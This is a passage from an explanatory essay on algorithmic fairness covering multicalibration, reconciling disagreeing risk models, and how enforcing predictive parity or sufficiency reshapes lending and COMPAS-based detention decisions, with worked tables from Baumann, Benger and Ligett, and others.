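The amount of data the algorithm needs grows slowly with the number of groups, roughly doubling when that number is squared, but it grows much faster as the tolerance shrinks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound under which halving the tolerance multiplies the required sample by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no method can be dramatically faster for every kind of collection of groups.

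In a 2024 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman doubts how much of this carries over to practice. Work on multicalibration is mostly theoretical and has far fewer empirical results than work on other ways of measuring uncertainty. Hullman also cites medical researchers who call calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian, although some of them still think it worth testing whether specific groups receive poor predictions.

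The guarantee also covers only groups that the recorded data can identify. If a bank's data contain nothing that distinguishes reliable borrowers in a disadvantaged group, multicalibration cannot help those borrowers, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Multicalibration does not correct label bias either, because the algorithm treats the recorded outcomes as correct.

### When two good scores disagree

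Two multicalibrated scores can give the same person different values. Suppose the collection contains only the groups X, Y, men and women. The original score of 0.5 for all 400 people is calibrated for all four groups, and so is the corrected score, which is either 0.7 or 0.3 and therefore differs from the original by 0.2 for everyone.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use such a disagreement to improve at least one of the scores. Their method first selects everyone whose second score is noticeably higher than their first. In the example, these are the men in X and the women in Y, who average 0.5 on the first score and 0.7 on the second. The group's outcome rate cannot match both averages, so at least one score must be wrong. Here 140 of the 200 people have the outcome, so the first score is wrong. The method corrects it as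 in multicalibration and repeats the comparison until the scores agree for nearly everyone. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by other researchers that also makes the scores agree on the best decision for each person.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) uses this result to respond to the reference class problem. For a single prediction, two equally reasonable groups can give different probabilities, and there may be no data to decide between them. But an institution that makes thousands of predictions can test any widespread disagreement. If a hospital has two models of which patients will need readmission, and they differ for many patients, it can test where they disagree instead of choosing between them arbitrarily.

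The paper estimates that making two models agree to within five percentage points for 95 percent of patients would take about 800 rounds of correction and outcomes for about 34,000 patients, if the models start with a mean squared error of at most 0.1. These figures are only rough because they leave out constant factors. The requirement does not grow with the amount of information in each patient's record.

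The models still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gains nothing from knowing that the models agree about almost everyone else. They suggest that because there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favors the person.

### How far this answers Hu

These methods deal well with errors like the one in Hu's main example, where an algorithm's scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, gets a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome rate is 80 percent for white people and for 20-year-olds, but 67.5 percent for women and 70 percent for 20-year-old white women. With enough data, multicalibration would find this error and move Emily's score to about 7.

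Hu argues that multicalibration only approaches a solution, because any imperfect algorithm leaves some groups miscalibrated. This argument is most persuasive for groups that the data do not record. Suppose defendants with family nearby reoffend less often, but courts don't record who has family nearby. Among defendants with identical records and a score of 0.5, 30 percent of those with family nearby reoffend, compared with 70 percent of the others. Two models trained on these records could both give all of these defendants 0.5. Comparing the models would not reveal that the score is 20 points too high for those with family nearby and 20 points too low for the others.

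Roth and colleagues accept that a prediction is then an average over people with the same record, but deny that this differs sharply from an individual probability. They add that their method guarantees that predictions agree, but not that they are true. Suppose a forecaster gives every day a 50 percent chance of rain, but God chose all the rainy days at random before time began. Nobody could use rainfall data to distinguish this from a world where every day really has a 50 percent chance. Two forecasters who agree on 50 percent have no reason to change their minds until somebody makes better predictions.

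The 2025 reply therefore answers the worry that a large institution's predictions must be arbitrary. But it does not show that equal scores mean the same thing for two people, and its defenders concede that the problem remains for single predictions.

### Equal evidence given what is known

A defender of calibration can avoid most of Hu's objection by claiming only that a score is equally strong evidence in either group for someone who knows the score and the person's group, not that it is the person's real probability. In the table, a court that knows whether defendants belong to X or Y, but not their sex, has no reason to treat a score of 0.5 differently in the two groups. Sufficiency requires exactly this, and it does not depend on finding anyone's true reference class.

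This seems to be enough for Hedden's argument about evidence. Hu anticipates this argument and objects that a lack of information may force a judge to rely on race without making race a good reference class. The objection is correct, but every estimate leaves out some information, and a judge still has to decide on the available evidence.

The weaker claim does remove race's special status, because sex or employment matters just as much as evidence if it changes the outcome rate. A court that knows each defendant's age, sex and charge needs a score that is calibrated for groups defined by all of these. This suggests basing the collection of groups for multicalibration on whatever the decision-maker will know, as far as the data allow. Anyone who wants to give priority to race needs a different reason, such as its history as a basis for mistreatment. Hu allows for such reasons, and for using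 calibration as a diagnostic test.

Treating people alike when the evidence about them is equal also does not settle how much a decision-maker ought to find out. A court that could easily have asked about defendants' families cannot fully answer their complaints by saying that it treated everyone alike on the evidence it had. A bank could offer the same defense if it scored applicants by neighborhood and never asked for their financial records.

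## Imposing predictive parity on decisions, 2019 to 2026

The arguments so far have mostly used predictive parity to judge past decisions. A legislator could instead require it and let banks, courts and employers comply in whatever way they find least burdensome. Since 2019, computer scientists have worked out what compliance would look like. A single cut-off applied to calibrated scores usually gives groups different PPVs, so a decision-maker who wants parity has to change the decisions for some people, and the effects depend largely on which people those are.

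### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues studied whether separate cut-offs for each group can equalize PPV and NPV. If the same score values occur in every group, separate cut-offs can equalize either measure, but in general not both. If the values differ, it may be impossible to equalize even one. Suppose a score gives 0.4 to everyone in one group and 0.3 to everyone in another, because those are the base rates. The score is calibrated, but whomever the decision-maker selects, PPV will be 40 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other.

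Their solution is to let the system defer some cases to another process, such as a more careful human review. With two cut-offs per group, the system selects everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and defers the people in between. Suitable cut-offs make both PPV and NPV equal across groups among the people who receive a decision.

Another version also equalizes the error rates. The system defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on their score and group, so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in each group. Any single cut-off then gives the groups the same PPV, FOR, false positive rate and false negative rate.

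In the worked example from the first section, half of group X scores 0.6 and half scores 0.2, while a quarter of group Y scores 0.6 and three quarters score 0.2. The court could defer 250 members of X who score 0.6 and 250 members of Y who score 0.2. Each group would then have 250 people at 0.6 and 500 at 0.2, as in Beigang's matched comparison. An auditor who uses matching just leaves people out of a comparison, but the court still has to decide the cases it deferred.

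The deferred people from X all have the higher score and those from Y all have the lower one, so they are not the hard cases. If a second judge applied the original cut-off to them, the court would end up with the same decisions it started with. Canetti and colleagues, who tried several ways of deferring on the COMPAS data, acknowledge that the impossibility theorems still apply to the process as a whole. They suggest that the process might still count as procedurally fair if the second stage never made mistakes, but few institutions have such a stage.

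### The most profitable way to comply

Most institutions have to decide every case. Baumann and colleagues derived the best rules for a decision-maker who must do so while meeting PPV parity. They assume that the decision-maker knows each person's probability of the outcome, gains something by selecting a person who has it, and loses something by selecting a person who does not. The total value of the decisions is then

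number selected × [PPV × gain − (1 − PPV) × loss]

Fixing a target PPV also fixes the value per person selected. If that value is positive, the decision-maker does best by selecting as many people as the target allows.

PPV is the average probability among the people selected. Suppose the target PPV is above the group's base rate. If the decision-maker selects people in order from highest to lowest probability, the average starts high and falls toward the base rate. Stopping when the average reaches the target produces an ordinary cut-off. No larger selection can meet the target, because its average would be too low even if it consisted of the people with the highest probabilities.

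Suppose the target is below the group's base rate. Selecting everyone would give an average equal to the base rate, which is too high, so the decision-maker has to leave somebody out. Leaving out the people with the highest probabilities lowers the average fastest. The best rule therefore selects everyone below a certain probability and refuses everyone above it, which Baumann and colleagues call an extreme form of within-group unfairness. Similarly, under FOR parity, when the target FOR is above a group's base rate, the decision-maker refuses the people with the highest probabilities and selects the rest.

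Even without a ceiling, parity can have perverse effects. In the altered version of the worked example, 200 members of X score 0.9, 300 score 0.6 and 500 score 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 gives X a PPV of 0.72, compared with 0.6 for Y. Nobody in Y scores above 0.6, so Y's PPV cannot rise, and parity requires X's to fall. The court's best way to comply is to keep detaining the same people and also detain 150 members of X who score only 0.2, which lowers X's PPV to 390/650, or 0.6. On average, 120 of those 150 would not have reoffended, and nobody in Y is better off.

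### A bank under PPV parity

Baumann and colleagues simulated a bank that gains 7 when a borrower repays and loses 3 when one defaults. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to anyone with more than a 30 percent chance of repaying, where expected gains equal expected losses. The researchers applied PPV parity to three populations, each with a disadvantaged and an advantaged group.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
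|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the advantaged group | Same as the other | Same as the other | One tenth of the other |
| Base rate (disadvantaged, advantaged) | 58%, 60% | 39%, 60% | 39%, 60% |
| PPV with a cut-off of 0.3 (disadvantaged, advantaged) | 65%, 63% | 51%, 63% | 51%, 63% |
| PPV under parity | 64% | 60% | 56% |
| Disadvantaged applicants who get loans | Above 0.27 | Above 0.44 | Above 0.37 |
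| Advantaged applicants who get loans | Above 0.33 | Above 0.08 | Below 0.84 |

Parity slightly favors the disadvantaged group in population 1 but favors the advantaged group in population 2. There, the share of disadvantaged applicants who get loans falls from about 65 to 41 percent, while the share of advantaged applicants rises from 92 to nearly 100 percent. Linn's rule had a similar effect in Cole's example from the 1970s. Baumann and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because a disadvantaged group tends to have the lower PPV under a single cut-off when the groups' probabilities have similarly shaped distributions.

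Population 3 differs from population 2 only in the size of the advantaged group, yet the bank now refuses loans to that group's best applicants, about 12 percent of the group, because they are too likely to repay. It lends to all of the 8 percent whom it would normally turn away as bad risks.

The ceiling is profitable because the other group is so large. The ceiling costs the bank about a quarter of its profit on the small group but only 3 percent of its profit on the large one, whereas using the cut-offs from population 2 would cost it 12 percent of its profit on the large group. Applicants from the small group would have a reason to make themselves look less creditworthy.

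### Courts with different priorities

Baumann and colleagues also trained a model on ProPublica's COMPAS data and compared white defendants with all others. They considered three courts. One weighs both kinds of mistake equally, while each of the others gives one kind ten times the weight of the other. The table shows the risk above which each court would detain someone.

| Court's view | No constraint | PPV parity (white, non-white) | FOR parity (white, non-white) |
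|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.47 |
| Mistaken detention much worse | 0.85 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| Mistaken release much worse | 0.15 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.15 |

Detention is a burden, so a lower cut-off is harsher. Non-white defendants face the lower cut-off in five of the six constrained cases. Under FOR parity, the court that most wants to avoid mistaken detentions would release nearly every white defendant but detain non-white defendants with a risk of 62 percent. Under PPV parity, the court that most wants to avoid mistaken releases would detain almost all non-white defendants.

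Base rates explain that last result. Without a constraint, this court's PPV is 42 percent for white defendants and 50 percent for non-white defendants. The base rate among non-white defendants is 49 percent, so an ordinary cut-off cannot bring their PPV below that level. The court gets as close as it can by detaining nearly everyone in the group. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-white group had been much smaller, the court would have released its most dangerous members instead.

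### When ordinary cut-offs remain optimal

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found a condition that rules out such results:

lowest PPV of any group at the unconstrained cut-off ≥ highest base rate of any group

If the condition holds, every optimal rule under PPV parity selects the members of each group most likely to have the positive outcome. It always holds when every group's base rate is below the unconstrained cut-off, because a group's PPV cannot be lower than the cut-off. Hiring for a job that few applicants could do well is one example, and lending can be another if defaults are so costly that the bank demands a high chance of repayment.

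In the bank simulation, population 1 meets the condition because its lowest PPV, 63 percent, exceeds its highest base rate, 60 percent. Populations 2 and 3 do not, because their lowest PPV is 51 percent. The bank still used ordinary cut-offs in population 2, where the groups were equally large, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

Zeng and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, ordinary cut-offs stop being optimal once the group with the low PPV makes up a large enough share of the population. Their formula can give a higher share than necessary. For the distributions in the bank simulation, it gives about 99.6 percent, but in population 3 a ceiling was already optimal at 91 percent.

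They recommend that decision-makers check the condition before imposing PPV parity, and use a different fairness measure if it fails. Where it holds, parity may reduce accuracy only slightly. In one simulation with base rates of 20 and 60 percent, closing an 11-point gap in PPV reduced accuracy from 78.1 to 77.8 percent. They also equalized PPV between men and women for a model that labels photographs of celebrities. For the label "attractive", the gap fell from 17 to 7.5 points and accuracy from 82.6 to 82.5 percent. Only one of the 27 labels they studied, "young", violated the condition.

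Accuracy is a poor guide to how parity affects the people involved. When parity changes only close decisions, accuracy barely moves, because approving someone just above the cut-off is nearly as likely to be a mistake as approving someone just below it, but each of those decisions can still determine whether a person gets a loan.

### Adding FOR parity

Sufficiency also requires equal false omission rates (FORs). At a given positive predictive value (PPV), a group's FOR depends only on how many of its members the decision-maker selects. If the PPV is above the base rate, selecting more people lowers the FOR, so the ordinary cut-off that achieves this PPV also gives the lowest possible FOR. That minimum usually differs between groups. The decision-maker then has to raise the lower FOR to match the other group's by selecting fewer people from the group with the lower minimum, without changing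 that group's PPV.

A stricter cut-off would not work, because it would raise the PPV. The decision-maker has to drop some of the people most likely to have the outcome along with less likely ones, so it refuses some people who are more likely to have the outcome than others it selects. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the optimal rule under sufficiency causes within-group unfairness in all but one of the groups. The exception is when the groups' lowest FORs are equal, as they were when the court detained 150 more members of X and FOR remained 0.2 in both groups.

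In all three bank populations, the within-group unfairness under sufficiency affected the advantaged group. With different gains and losses, it could affect the disadvantaged group instead.

### An exact method for scores with few values

Baumann and colleagues assume that probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. Many real scores take only a few values, such as the ten in COMPAS. Benger and Ligett solved the problem exactly for such scores when they are group-calibrated. Their method treats each combination of PPV and FOR as a point on a graph.

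1. For each selection rate, select the people with the highest scores first, and use a lottery among those with the lowest score that still qualifies. This gives the highest PPV and lowest FOR possible at that rate.
2. Mix this rule with a lottery that ignores scores. The more weight the lottery has, the closer both PPV and FOR come to the group's base rate. On the graph, the mixtures form a straight line.
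3. Draw these lines for every selection rate. Together they fill a region that contains every combination the group can achieve.
4. Find where the regions of the two groups overlap. Sufficiency requires the same combination in both groups, so only these points qualify.
5. Search the edge of the overlap for the best point. At any given overall selection rate, a higher PPV means fewer mistakes, so the best rule must lie on the edge.

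A point on the edge of the overlap is usually on the edge of only one group's region. An ordinary cut-off can achieve that point for that group, with a lottery at the cut-off if necessary. The point lies inside the other group's region, so the decision-maker has to use chance or depart from the ranking in some other way for that other group.

Suppose one of Benger and Ligett's test cases describes loan applicants, with 1,000 people in each group. In group A, 150 people score 0.9, 150 score 0.7, 300 score 0.5, 300 score 0.2 and 100 score 0.1. In group B, 400 score 0.85, 450 score 0.3 and 150 score 0.12. No rule is more accurate than lending to everyone who scores above 0.6. This rule gives group A a PPV of 80 percent and an FOR of 31 percent, and group B a PPV of 85 percent and an FOR of 25.5 percent.

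The most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency leaves every decision in group A unchanged and makes the decisions in group B worse. Group B's base rate is 49.3 percent, so by the formula that links base rates to selection rates, the bank has to lend to

(0.493 − 0.314) / (0.8 − 0.314) = 36.8 percent of group B

If all these loans went to people who score 0.85, PPV would still be 85 percent. The bank therefore picks 14 percent of group B at random and gives each of them a 36.8 percent chance of a loan, whatever their score. Among the rest of the group, it lends to 92 percent of those who score 0.85 and to nobody else.

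| Score in group B | People | Loans with a cut-off of 0.6 | Loans under sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 400 | 400 | 337 |
| 0.3 | 450 | 0 | 23 |
| 0.12 | 150 | 0 | 8 |
| PPV | | 85% | 80% |
| FOR | | 25.5% | 31% |

Sixty-three applicants who would probably have repaid lose their loans, and 31 who probably won't repay get loans. Accuracy across both groups falls from about 75 to 72 percent. Nobody in group A gains, so the leveling-down objection applies here too.

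Sometimes the regions do not overlap. The bank can then satisfy sufficiency only by giving everyone in at least one group the same decision. It could, for instance, lend to everyone in the group with the higher base rate and to nobody in the other. This always satisfies sufficiency, because sufficiency compares people from different groups who received the same decision, and here there are none. Benger and Ligett note that an overlap becomes less likely as the number of groups grows.

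### What sufficiency changes in real data

Benger and Ligett applied their method to FICO credit scores, COMPAS scores, and census data on incomes in California. For COMPAS, they assumed that each score corresponds to the same risk for Black and white defendants, which is roughly true.

| | Credit (white, Black) | COMPAS (white, Black) | Income above $50,000 (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV without a constraint | 91%, 79% | 66%, 68% | 80%, 76% |
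| FOR without a constraint | 20%, 13% | 33%, 36% | 17%, 14% |
| PPV under sufficiency | 91% | 64% | 78% |
| FOR under sufficiency | 23% | 33% | 15% |
| Accuracy without a constraint | 88.2% | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy under sufficiency | 86.8% | 65.6% | 81.7% |

The loss of accuracy is again small. In the credit and COMPAS data, the within-group unfairness falls on white people, because an ordinary cut-off achieves the required PPV and FOR for Black people. But in both cases the cut-off for Black people shifts to their disadvantage. The bank has to lend to fewer Black borrowers to raise their repayment rate from 79 to 91 percent, and the court has to flag more Black defendants to lower their PPV from 68 to 64 percent.

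The court flags every Black defendant who scores at least 5. No ordinary cut-off gives white defendants the same PPV and FOR, but a cut-off of 6 comes closest.

The algorithm can also search for the rule that satisfies sufficiency and comes closest to separation. For COMPAS, that rule was nearly as accurate, at 65.3 percent. But among people with the same outcome, the share flagged in each group still differed from the overall share by about 15 percentage points on average. For credit scores, the difference was 7 points.

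Exact parity depends on exact calibration, which no institution can count on. Benger and Ligett prove that if no score is off by more than some amount in either group, the gaps in PPV and FOR are each at most twice that amount. Scores that are wrong by up to 3 percentage points, for example, can cause gaps of up to 6 points. In practice the gaps were much smaller. With income scores that were only approximately calibrated, the method reduced the average gap in PPV from 3.6 points to 0.5 and in FOR from 3.3 points to 0.4. With only a tenth of the data for calibration, the gaps usually stayed below one point.

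### More than two categories

Many decisions have more than two possible results, such as credit tiers or levels of urgency in a hospital. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) extended predictive parity to these cases in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. For each category, the share of people placed in it who really belong there must be the same in every group. They measure unfairness as the largest gap in this share between any two groups in any category, and they can treat each combination of attributes, such as race and sex, as a separate group.

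For yes-or-no decisions, this condition amounts to equal PPV and equal NPV, which is sufficiency. With more than two categories, it is weaker than sufficiency, as Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores which category mislabeled people belong in. Suppose a hospital's "urgent" label is right for 70 percent of the patients who receive it in each of two groups. In the first group, the other 30 percent are emergencies who need immediate help, but in the second they need only routine care. The hospital passes this test even though the label is far more dangerous for the first group. The measure is a tool for auditing, and Grazioso and colleagues do not derive the decisions an institution would make if it had to satisfy it.

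### Enforcing parity and testing for it

These results are a strong argument against requiring institutions to change their decisions until parity holds. The requirement can set a higher threshold for a disadvantaged group, exclude the best candidates or replace judgment with a lottery, sometimes without helping anyone in the other group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, questions whether such interventions are appropriate when they leave some subgroups significantly worse off. The interventions also require institutions to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. Hellman argues that US constitutional law forbids this when the group is a race.

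A legal ban on ceilings, which a defender of PPV parity might propose, would protect the strongest applicants in the advantaged group but harm disadvantaged applicants near the cut-off. In population 3, the bank could no longer bring the advantaged group's PPV below its base rate of 60 percent. It would have to raise the other group's PPV to that level, which means a cut-off of about 0.44 for disadvantaged applicants instead of 0.37. Under full sufficiency, a ban on within-group unfairness would allow only ordinary cut-offs that happen to give both groups the same PPV and FOR, and such cut-offs may not exist.

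Ceilings are a particular weakness of PPV parity and FOR parity. According to Baumann and colleagues, a decision-maker who has to equalize selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates does best with ordinary cut-offs. The need for lotteries is less distinctive, because a bank that has to equalize both error rates at once may also need one, as with the loans that satisfied Grant's criterion.

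The case against using parity as a test is weaker. An institution that finds a gap in PPV can investigate the cause without changing decisions just to close it. If the gap exists because the model has too little data about one group, collecting more may reduce it and improve the predictions. This would not lead to any of the perverse rules above.

Whether a model passes can depend on the cut-off, which limits what a test can reveal. With the same model and no constraint, the court that most feared mistaken detentions had a PPV of 92 percent for both white and non-white defendants, while the court that most feared mistaken releases had PPVs of 42 and 50 percent. Baumann and colleagues therefore reject Northpointe's approach of judging a tool by its PPV and FOR alone.

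A decision-maker can also pass a test of PPV by making worse decisions, as the bank did when it refused its best applicants. An auditor who has the scores can catch this by checking whether the bank refused anyone who scored higher than an applicant it approved from the same group. Unlike the PPV test, this check requires no data on who repaid.
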